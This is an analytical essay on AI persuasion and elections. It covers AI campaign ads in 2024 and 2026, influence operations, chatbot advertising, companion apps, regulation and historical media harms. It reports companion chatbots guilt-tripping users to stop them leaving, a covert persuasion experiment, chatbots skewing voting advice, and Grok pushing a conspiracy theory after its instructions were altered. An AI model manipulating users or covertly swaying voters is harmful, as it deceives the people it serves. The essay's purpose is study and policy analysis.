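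The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, collected by *WIRED* magazine. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a real video. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The American fact-checker PolitiFact also concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in misinformation about the 2024 presidential race, because people mostly kept using staged or misdescribed pictures.

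These counts show that the flood of convincing fakes many experts predicted for 2024 did not arrive. They are weak evidence of the effects on voters, because one fake can matter more than a thousand others.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 cycle than in the 2024 cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted about $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported at least $19.7 million for the 2026 cycle by May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported just under $80 million, on 164 advertisements, by early September. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the final total at $187 million and reported that 90%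 of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The project found these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, so it must have missed those that looked real and carried no label. Spending on all political advertising also rises as a vote approaches, which explains part of the growth within 2026 but can't explain a rise of more than 3,000 times over the previous cycle.

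Some of the advertisements used faked footage of opponents speaking. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. In Texas, fake clips showed the Democrat James Talarico reading out posts from X. PolitiFact pointed out that he had written the posts but had never recorded the clips. Viewers who learn that the clips are fake may still correctly believe that he wrote the posts, which makes the damage harder to define.

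Others were closer to cartoons. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes one showing a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton under the words "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has an interest in making American elections look bad, but it took its spending figures from the Wesleyan project.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. It is unknown whether any of them changed votes. Earlier experiments on ordinary campaign advertisements found very small effects, and AI production does not itself make viewers pay more attention. AI does make advertisements cheaper and quicker to produce, which is why Republicans said they use it, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). But showing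 the advertisements was still expensive. By October, campaigns had spent $137 million to get 220 of them seen, or about $620,000 each.

Some campaign operatives told Axios that most voters can now spot a fake and may punish the campaign behind it. If they are right, audiences adapted within four years of ChatGPT's release, as the early-window hypothesis predicts. But this is the opinion of people who make campaign ads, and it seems inconsistent with how many fakes they made. PolitiFact notes that a 2025 study found campaigns wary of AI because they feared a bad reaction from the public and the media. By 2026 that caution was fading.

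Political groups also began trying to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. Xinhua cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information. Still, one in five voters planned to use it to research a race, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Run for Something, a left-wing group, now sells candidates a tool that tracks language models' answers about them and suggests ways to change those answers. The Center for Campaign Innovation does similar research for the right.

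Chatbots have a mixed record of accuracy on elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found in 2026 that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about voting. Most of them could not recognise AI-made pictures or recordings, even ones they had made themselves. Before the Netherlands' election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views. This seems to have been unintentional, and no one knows how many real voters followed such advice.

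### State-backed operations

In its first report on covert influence, in May 2024, OpenAI described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write posts, translate articles and fix code. Hardly anyone read the text that most of them produced, and none rated above the second step on OpenAI's six-step scale of how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts.

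Later cases were more ambitious. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than a hundred fake political accounts on Facebook and X. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should like or share someone else's post. In October 2026 OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 made-up stories, credited to seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them, according to Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher whom Ahmed quotes. These outlets already had readers, and the earlier operations had failed for lack of them.

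In one of the few measurements of what AI adds to a real propaganda campaign, Linvill and his colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia. The site had been copying and rewriting other sites' articles before it began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. Its daily output then more than doubled and covered more subjects, and American readers found the new articles as persuasive and credible as the old ones. The researchers could not tell whether more people read or believed the site's articles as a result.

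Governments use AI openly too. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre notes in *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy* (Frances, 2026) that the Trump administration had circulated at least 14 AI-generated images in a year, including an altered photograph that made a woman appear to cry during her arrest. When reporters asked about it, the White House said that "the memes will continue."

### Two readings of a quiet record

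The social scientists Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that the feared harm did not appear, and that the reasons for this will last. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and earlier work, they say the internet already held more false content than anyone could read. Using AI to produce more changes little, because people's attention is limited and most misinformation reaches a small group who go looking for it. Better fakes don't help much either, since a crude one will satisfy somebody who wants to believe it. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about demand.

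The midterm figures support this argument, because campaigns still had to pay to reach an audience. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because users come to them with questions. A company that wanted its chatbot to favour one party would not need to pay for attention or compete with other posts in a feed.

Pierre, by contrast, expects chatbots to replace the people who used to run fake accounts, and to tailor propaganda to each reader's personal data. He quotes Vanderbilt University professors Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, who wrote in 2025 that AI propaganda was already "operational." They had studied leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had built profiles of members of the US Congress. The profiles are evidence that someone is preparing to persuade, but not that anyone has been persuaded. Pierre also concedes that moral panics tend to follow new technologies.

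The stronger reason to worry is that AI persuasion could go undetected. AI companies can find operations only among their own users, so they can't detect one that runs a downloaded model on a private computer. The operations they report may be the careless ones. A conversation with a chatbot also leaves no public trace, unlike a television advertisement or a post. The eight-week covert chatbot campaign moved opinion by about one point, and pre-election polls are often wrong by three or more. A real campaign with the same effect could decide a close race without showing up in the polls.

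A harm too small to detect is far less serious than the religious wars that alarmed Harari. The record to 2026 rules out large, obvious effects on elections in the countries that researchers have watched closely. It doesn't rule out small ones, and it provides even less evidence about countries with few researchers and fact-checkers.

Fakes may also do their damage by making people doubt what is true. In Engelsberg Ideas, Klaassen calls pervasive doubt the immediate danger, and Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts saying the same during the midterms. Some evidence comes from experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno with more than 15,000 Americans, in which politicians caught in real scandals dismissed the reports as fake. The lie won back some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but not when there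 was a video. They collected their data before convincing AI video existed, so video may no longer give that protection. If it doesn't, audiences' wariness is doing harm as well as good.

### Advertising inside chatbots

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. The commercial reason is that most users don't pay. Of the more than 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week in December 2026, just over 100 million paid, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet DoNews.

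OpenAI promised that advertisements in ChatGPT would be labelled, appear separately from answers and have no influence on them. It also said it would keep advertisements away from conversations about politics and health. The separation matters because Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot's own recommendations swayed shoppers far more than sponsored listings on a search page. OpenAI's rule allows advertisements similar to those listings but forbids paid recommendations in the chatbot's answers.

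AI companies have not settled on a common norm for advertising. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of it. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its assistant to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in Europe and a few other places. A user who asks about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. This gives Meta a reason to keep people talking to the assistant, though it doesn't slant the answers.

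Companies can withdraw any of these promises, as the American broadcasters did after six years with their rule against selling airtime for controversial issues. Outsiders would also struggle to prove a breach, because a chatbot words its answer differently for each user and there is no standard answer to compare it with.

### Companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, 72% of teenagers said they had tried one, and about half used one regularly. Such apps make money when people stay, so their makers have a motive to persuade users not to leave.

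Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about four out of ten, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty, acted needy or hinted that it had more to tell. In experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some said they would be more likely to give up the app. As with the covert political assistant, users who notice manipulation may leave, but here the tactic had already prolonged a conversation.

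It is less clear whether companions make people lonelier. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share has stayed the same, it amounts to about 1.8 million people.

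The worst cases have reached the courts. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and later settled the case in January 2026. A single case can rarely establish that a chatbot's messages caused a death, but the lawsuits changed the company's rules within about a year, much faster than comparable changes came to social media.

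### The law in December 2026

Governments wrote rules for AI persuasion unusually early in its spread. China's internet regulator adopted its first rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The EU's ban on manipulative AI systems took effect when ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users, or 5% of the world's population. By contrast, Germany passed its law on hateful posts after social media had been spreading for more than a decade.

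| Rule | In force since | What it forbids or requires | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on robocalls | February 2024 | No AI voices in automated calls without consent | None so far |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | February 2025 | No harmful manipulation or deception | None so far |
| EU transparency duties | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older systems | Chatbots identify themselves; AI content carries hidden marks; deepfakes carry labels | Too new to tell |
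| US state laws on election deepfakes | 2019 onwards; at least 28 states by the end of 2025 | Mostly labels on deepfakes of candidates near an election | Most AI campaign videos in 2026 had no label |
| California's law on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Disclosure, reminders to minors, plans for suicidal users | None so far; companies first report to the state in July 2027 |
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI content | No independent measurement |

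The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices banned under the EU's AI Act, starting with harmful manipulation and deception. This first ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm follows or is likely. A chatbot that urged a user towards suicide could meet all these conditions, but one that used a few false statistics to argue for a tax cut probably would not.

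Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but few regulators have been in place to impose them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), Poland's AI office was the first national enforcement body in the EU to start operating. It opened on 28 October 2026, twenty months after the ban took effect.

The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explains that chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and that anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Publishers must also disclose AI text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it. AI companies must add marks to their output that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave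 companies until 2 December to do this for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Officials had still not finished the common technical standards for marking, so some companies had to comply without knowing exactly what was required.

These duties limit what companies may hide, but the law firm Paul Weiss stresses that they do not restrict what anyone may use AI for. That is a weakness if the aim is to reduce persuasion. In the experiments, telling people that a chatbot was an AI did not protect them, while revealing its instructions did, and the Act requires only the first of these disclosures. Hidden marks could help by letting platforms find and label fakes automatically, but only if the platforms read them. In 2025 the investigative newsletter *Indicator* posted 516 AI-made items on the main platforms,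 which labelled only about 30% of them.

The 2026 regulation gave makers of "high-risk" systems a longer delay. Their duties to assess risks and provide for human oversight will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The high-risk list includes AI meant to influence elections or how people vote, so these duties will not yet apply when France elects a president in April 2027.

The United States has no federal law on AI in campaigns (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). But only eighteen days after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

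Most state laws on election deepfakes require a label, and a few, such as those in Texas and Minnesota, ban deceptive deepfakes in the weeks before an election. Courts have been hostile to the stricter laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one for restricting free speech and the other for conflicting with Section 230. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the number of unlabeled advertisements to the patchwork of state laws. Many campaigns ran their advertisements in states that don't require labels, so a missing label doesn't prove that a campaign broke the law.

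Campaigns have good reason to leave AI labels off their advertisements when they can. When researchers at New York University tested the wording that Michigan and Florida require, viewers thought less of the candidate who had made the advertisement. In attack advertisements, the label hurt the attacker and did not protect the target. Requiring labels might therefore discourage campaigns from making deepfakes, even if the labels never correct what viewers believe.

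California and New York have the main laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a plan for suicidal users and to remind users every three hours that the companion is not human. California's law is similar, but its reminders are for minors, and it lets people who are harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law restricts the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found, unless those tactics also mislead users about whether they are talking to a person.

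In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them. According to CBS News, it opened a wider inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both. These inquiries don't prohibit anything by themselves, but the commission can already punish deceptive business practices, which might include a chatbot presenting a paid recommendation as its own.

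China's rules are the broadest. Since September 2025, services must put a visible label on AI text, pictures, sound and video that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file. Platforms must look for unlabelled AI content and mark it as suspected. Draft rules from December 2025 also covered emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, which would have to remind users to take a break after two hours. Separate rules from 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values." Chinese users therefore have more protection from anonymous fakes than Americans do, but less protection from their own government, because it decides what every legal chatbot may say about it.

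### What the companies forbid

OpenAI has banned the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying since before the 2024 elections. In January 2024 it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, which let voters talk to an imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Enforcement has been patchy. In 2023 *The Washington Post* got ChatGPT to write campaign messages for particular groups of voters, which the rules already prohibited. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tests for before releasing a model, and said it would address it through its usage rules instead.

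Anthropic had banned nearly all campaign and lobbying material, but in September 2025 it loosened its policy to let Claude do ordinary political writing, such as drafting a leaflet for a campaign volunteer. The policy now forbids deception, interference with voting and the targeting of individual voters. The new policy is easier to defend than a ban that nobody can enforce, but it requires the company to distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion.

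No published study shows that these policies have reduced persuasion. The companies' reports of closed accounts show that they catch some offenders, but in the Brennan Center's tests, image generators still made election fakes in the month before the midterms.

An AI company's usage policies bind its customers but not the company itself, whose staff can change what a chatbot says to everyone at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The change was obvious only because these answers were off topic. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it started publishing the instructions so that outsiders could check them.

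## What the record predicts about when AI persuasion will do harm

The table lists the worst measured harm from each medium, with the medium's reach, owners and rules at the time. It includes the votes Fox News moved, which are not clearly a harm, and the violence in Myanmar, although nobody has measured how much Facebook contributed to it.

| Medium | Introduced | Worst measured harm | Reach by then | Who controlled it | Rules | What ended the harm |
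|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print, Central Europe | c. 1450 | Witch trials, c. 1590 and c. 1630 | Judges and clergy; most people could not read | Many printers | Censorship of heresy | Stricter courts; perhaps religious peace |
| Film, United States | 1905 | Lynchings and Klan growth, 1915–25 | A fifth of white adults saw *The Birth of a Nation* | Private companies | Local bans, seldom effective | The tour ended in 1919, but Klan chapters outlasted it |
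| Radio, United States | 1920 | Coughlin's broadcasts, 1936–40 | 40% of families in 1930, 80% in 1940 | Private stations | Licensing; equal time for candidates | Broadcasters' code; war in Europe |
| Radio, Germany | 1923 | Nazi propaganda, 1933–41 | A third of households in 1934, 65% in 1938 | Nazi government | State control | Military defeat in 1945 |
| Television, United States | 1941 | Votes moved by Fox News, 2008 | Nearly all households | Private companies | No balance rule for cable | No clear end |
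| Radio, Rwanda | c. 1962 | Genocide, 1994 | 34% of households in 1991 | Extremists in government and their allies | Ban on incitement, not enforced | Rebel victory in the war |
| VKontakte, Russia | 2006 | Hate crimes, 2007–12 | Still spreading | One private company | Law against inciting hatred | Perhaps arrests of neo-Nazi gangs |
| Facebook, Myanmar | c. 2014 | Massacres of Rohingya, 2017 | About 20 million accounts for 54 million people | One foreign company; the army ran popular pages | Company rules, few reviewers | The army had driven most Rohingya out |

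### Which explanation fits which case

VKontakte fits the early-window hypothesis best, because its estimated effect on hate crime shrank within nine years, though police arrests may explain the decline. Myanmar also fits, as does film if ten to fourteen years counts as early. In the other five cases, the worst harm began 10 to 180 years after the medium arrived.

Control of the medium best explains the harm done by German radio, and it helps explain Rwanda and Myanmar. It can't explain the witch trials, the Klan or Coughlin, because many competing owners ran the media involved. Reach fits the cases of Coughlin and Fox News, but in Rwanda and Myanmar the media were far from fully adopted when the killing began.

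In all six violent cases, people feared or hated the victims before the medium arrived. Prior hostility is therefore the best guide to where a medium will do harm, but it doesn't help much in predicting when, because it had usually existed for decades or centuries. The timing depended on other events, such as a war, a new government or trials in a neighbouring town.

The harm seldom ended because audiences grew wiser. The prince-bishops of Bamberg and Würzburg each had at least 900 people executed in the witch hunts of 1626–1630. According to *Persecution of witches*, an article in the Bavarian history encyclopedia Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, those trials stopped when the emperor and the imperial courts insisted on ordinary legal procedure. By then accusations had also become dangerous to the local elite, who therefore had a reason to want them stopped.

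The end of one campaign also did not protect listeners from the next. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024) summarises work by Engist, Matzko and Merkus, who argue that right-wing broadcasters swayed their listeners' votes in the 1950s and 1960s. Radio was then thirty to fifty years old, and many of those listeners would have remembered Coughlin.

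The table can't show how often a new medium causes a disaster, because it leaves out three cases where nobody has found a comparable harm: Italian printing, the BBC and the first five years of German radio.

### A small model of timing

A simple calculation turns the difference between harm per person and total harm into a timetable. Let harm in year *t* be

$$H_t = R_t \times S_t$$

Here *R* is reach and *S* is susceptibility, the harm done per person reached. *S* is set at 1.0 in the first year. The values below are invented, so only their pattern matters.

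| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Susceptibility | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Harm, basic version | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Harm if each person learns only from their own use | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Harm if reach is 20, 60, 85, 90 and 90% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Harm if a new model raises susceptibility to 0.8 in year 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
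| Harm if a new owner quadruples hostile content in year 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.08 |

In the basic version, harm peaks in year 4, when susceptibility has fallen by more than half. The first two years account for only about a fifth of the five-year total. Between years 3 and 4, reach grows by a factor of 1.6 while susceptibility falls by a factor of 1.5, so harm rises slightly. Harm then falls in year 5 because reach grows by a factor of 1.125 while susceptibility falls by a factor of 1.33.

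The basic version assumes that everyone grows warier together, including people who have never used the medium. If people learn only from their own use, each year's newcomers start at 1.0. The peak stays in year 4 but is twice as high, because 30% of the population has just started using the medium.

With fast adoption, harm peaks earlier, in year 3, and the peak rises from 0.32 to 0.51. This version is closest to the early-window hypothesis. If nearly everyone adopted a medium in its first year, before anyone had learned to resist it, harm would peak immediately and then fall.

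The last two rows show how a medium that looks safe can become dangerous again. A more persuasive model in year 5 raises harm to more than twice its earlier peak. A takeover that quadruples hostile content in year 5 does more harm that year than the first four years did together (1.08 against 0.83). The same takeover in year 1 would have done only 0.20, because the medium had hardly any users. So a mature medium can be more useful to a propagandist than a new one, even though each user is harder to persuade.

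The model assumes that persuading twice as many people does twice the harm, but a few thousand votes matter only in a close election, and a mob may need a minimum number of people before it attacks. It also assumes that all harm comes from persuasion. Some broadcasts instead coordinate people who are already willing to kill, and susceptibility to those broadcasts might never fall.

Yearly counts also don't show when in the year persuasion happens. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested had an average effect of only 0.034 standard deviations, but the effect was 0.059 among people who had given it a chance to persuade them in the week before the survey, and 0.099 among those who had in the last day. People chose their own conversations, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that AI persuasion would move more votes in the last days of a campaign than in the months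 before.

### Where AI differs from earlier media

Companies replace their chatbots' models several times a year, whereas a radio in 1938 affected listeners much as one in 1928 had. If users have learned to recognise an old model's common phrases, a new model can make that knowledge obsolete. This moves the peak in harm later and could produce several peaks. A new model doesn't always have this effect, since a company can also train it to be more balanced.

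A chatbot also adapts to each person. Giving it facts about the user has added little to its persuasiveness so far, but the user's familiarity with it may matter more. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues began their covert campaign, users' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. If trust makes people easier to persuade, they could become more susceptible with use, and harm would come later. The evidence that trust has this effect is weak, because the campaign's larger effect on trusting users (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations) could easily be chance.

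Tailoring AI persuasion to each person also slows down the institutions that check claims. Newspapers could answer Coughlin's latest broadcast, but they can't answer millions of different private conversations.

Concentrated ownership makes a late, sudden peak in harm more likely. A handful of companies run the leading systems, so a change at one could affect hundreds of millions of people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not remove the companies' power. Even if every campaign could use the best model, its maker could decide which positions it will argue for.

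However, anyone can download other models and run them without the maker's permission. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that people can cheaply remove these models' safeguards. Misuse can therefore start early, without anyone capturing a company. But someone running a downloaded model still has to find an audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that online messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade. Downloadable models probably make some harm happen sooner but lower the late peak, because a captured chatbot would still have rivals.

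A chatbot can check claims for its user, and this is the difference most likely to reduce harm. Across nine trials in a review that Velez and colleagues cite, talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. People on X also ask its chatbot, Grok, whether other users' posts are true. If this habit spreads along with chatbots, susceptibility to every medium could fall faster than in the past, so harm would peak earlier and at a lower level.

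That holds only while the chatbot checking the claims isn't slanted. A German listener who doubted the radio in 1932 could buy a newspaper with a different owner. Somebody who asks the same chatbot for news, advice and fact-checks loses all three protections if its owner slants it. Other AI systems have also persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Being able to check claims with a chatbot therefore reduces harm in ordinary years but increases it after a takeover.

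### Predictions and dates

To turn the explanations into dates, we have to guess how fast people will adopt chatbots. About a third of American adults had tried ChatGPT by early 2025. Social media took roughly six years to go from a third of American adults to two-thirds, so even at that pace chatbots would reach two-thirds by about 2031. ChatGPT added about 800 million weekly users worldwide between February 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, half the world would use it every week by the end of 2032. Both projections are rough, and growth usually slows before everyone has joined.

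| Explanation | When AI persuasion should do most harm | What to watch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early window | Per user, harm should be clearly lower by 2028 among people who started in 2023; in total, it should peak in the United States by about 2031 and then fall | The effect of one unchanged model on new and long-time users | Long-time users in 2028 are as easy to persuade as newcomers |
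| Reach | Harm should rise until use levels off, around 2031 in the United States and after 2032 worldwide | The share of conversations that concern politics | Harm falls while political use is still growing |
| Control | Within months of a takeover, in any year | Who can change a model's instructions, and whether its political answers shift | Somebody slants a widely used chatbot and opinion hardly moves |
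| Prior hostility | During wars, economic crashes and disputed elections | Countries with similar AI use but different levels of conflict | Serious harm in a calm country with no old quarrel |

The early-window and reach explanations predict similar dates for total harm and differ mainly in what they predict afterward. Researchers could distinguish them soonest by measuring each year how the effect of AI persuasion varies with how long people have used AI.

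Surveys of how well people understand AI would be a poor substitute for measuring how easily it persuades them. The training game that Fan and colleagues tested raised players' AI literacy scores and made them harder to manipulate, but those scores did not predict which players gave in to manipulation. A government could therefore see literacy scores rise without knowing whether people had become harder to persuade.

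Reach depends less on the number of users than on the number of political conversations. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. Velez and colleagues report that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues, broadly defined, made up 5.75%. These figures give a baseline for the 2028 presidential election. If the 0.51% share grows several times over and the number of users also grows, the reach explanation predicts much more harm than in 2026.

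A company that controls a chatbot could use it for covert persuasion at any time, but outsiders can watch for this. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so auditors who ask the same political questions every week could notice when the answers change. A company that steered people towards the left or right on many subjects would be easier to catch than one that pushed a single policy. An audit could still miss a campaign aimed only at certain users, unless the auditors' accounts look like theirs.

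The most informative test would be a rule that lapses late in the adoption window. Suppose a company drops its ban on political campaigning in 2030. A month later, it would have about as many users as before, and they would be no less experienced. If political use and its effects then rose sharply, neither the medium's age nor its reach could explain the rise, just as neither could explain the reversal in German radio's effect in 1933. If little changed, that would be good evidence that users had learned to protect themselves.

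### What each explanation implies for policy

If the early-window hypothesis is right, protection should start now and focus on new users, wherever and whenever they start. A short warning during someone's first conversations would be easy to add, and experiments suggest it would help. Orchinik and Rand don't know whether their warning would also make people resist accurate arguments, which matters if chatbots are to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Emergency rules could have expiry dates, because the hypothesis implies that the danger will pass.

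If reach matters most, it is a mistake to give rules expiry dates. Rules should instead become stricter as a service grows, as they already do under European law for the largest online platforms. Limits on unsolicited contact would also help, since a persuasive model does little harm if it can't reach people. But these limits would also make it harder for small charities and local campaigners to reach people, when they could use cheap AI to compete with richer rivals.

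If prior hostility predicts harm, the money should go first to countries close to conflict, to pay for independent news and moderators who read the local languages before a crisis begins. A company that allocates money according to revenue may fund these countries last. Facebook had hardly any Burmese-speaking reviewers when Myanmar came online.

The control explanation conflicts most with the others, because the quickest way to protect a new audience is to give somebody authority over the medium. German governments did this with radio, and Hitler inherited that authority. Goebbels wrote of early 1933, in the edited diary he later published, that the Nazis could now "call on all the resources of the State" (quoted by Adena and colleagues). The Nazis still didn't have complete control of radio until the autumn, and by then they had already closed the independent newspapers, so central control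 mainly gave them speed.

The equivalent for AI would be an office that approves chatbots' political answers, or a law that lets ministers order changes to an AI model's instructions. Either might work well for years under a government that respected its limits. The model above suggests that this record should not reassure anyone, because the same takeover does more than five times as much harm in year 5 as in year 1.

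The imperial courts of 1630 had a safer kind of central power, because they could stop a prince-bishop's trials but not start their own. A similar regulator could order a company to end a deceptive campaign and publish its chatbot's instructions, but could not decide what the chatbot tells people instead. That would make the regulator less useful to a would-be dictator. However, it might act late, as those courts did, after many hundreds of people had died.

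Other defences don't depend on controlling AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even when somebody misuses one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides such measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage, with election manipulation as one example. For AI persuasion, that could mean penalties for fake robocalls, election offices that can quickly answer voters' questions about rumours, and courts that can rule on a disputed result before the winner takes office.

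This approach helps under all four explanations. Württemberg's central council saved lives without having to predict when the next witch panic would start. But resilience is loosely defined, and nobody has measured how much AI persuasion a given amount of it would prevent.

Building resilience may also be slow. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases, and says caution about such failures helps keep the AI used in some fields decades behind the state of the art. No comparable caution slows down a person who opens a free chatbot. The courts, schools and election offices that would have to defend people change as slowly as hospitals, so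 the audience for chatbots is growing faster than they can adapt. This is the best argument for building resilience early, even if the worst harm is years away.

These policies also differ in how much harm they do if the theory behind them is wrong. A warning to new users wastes a few seconds of their time if people never learn to resist AI. Public audits waste some money if nobody ever tries to take control of a chatbot. Central power over chatbots' political answers is much harder to undo, and it would be most useful to whoever seized it in the 2030s, when most people may be using the systems it governs.
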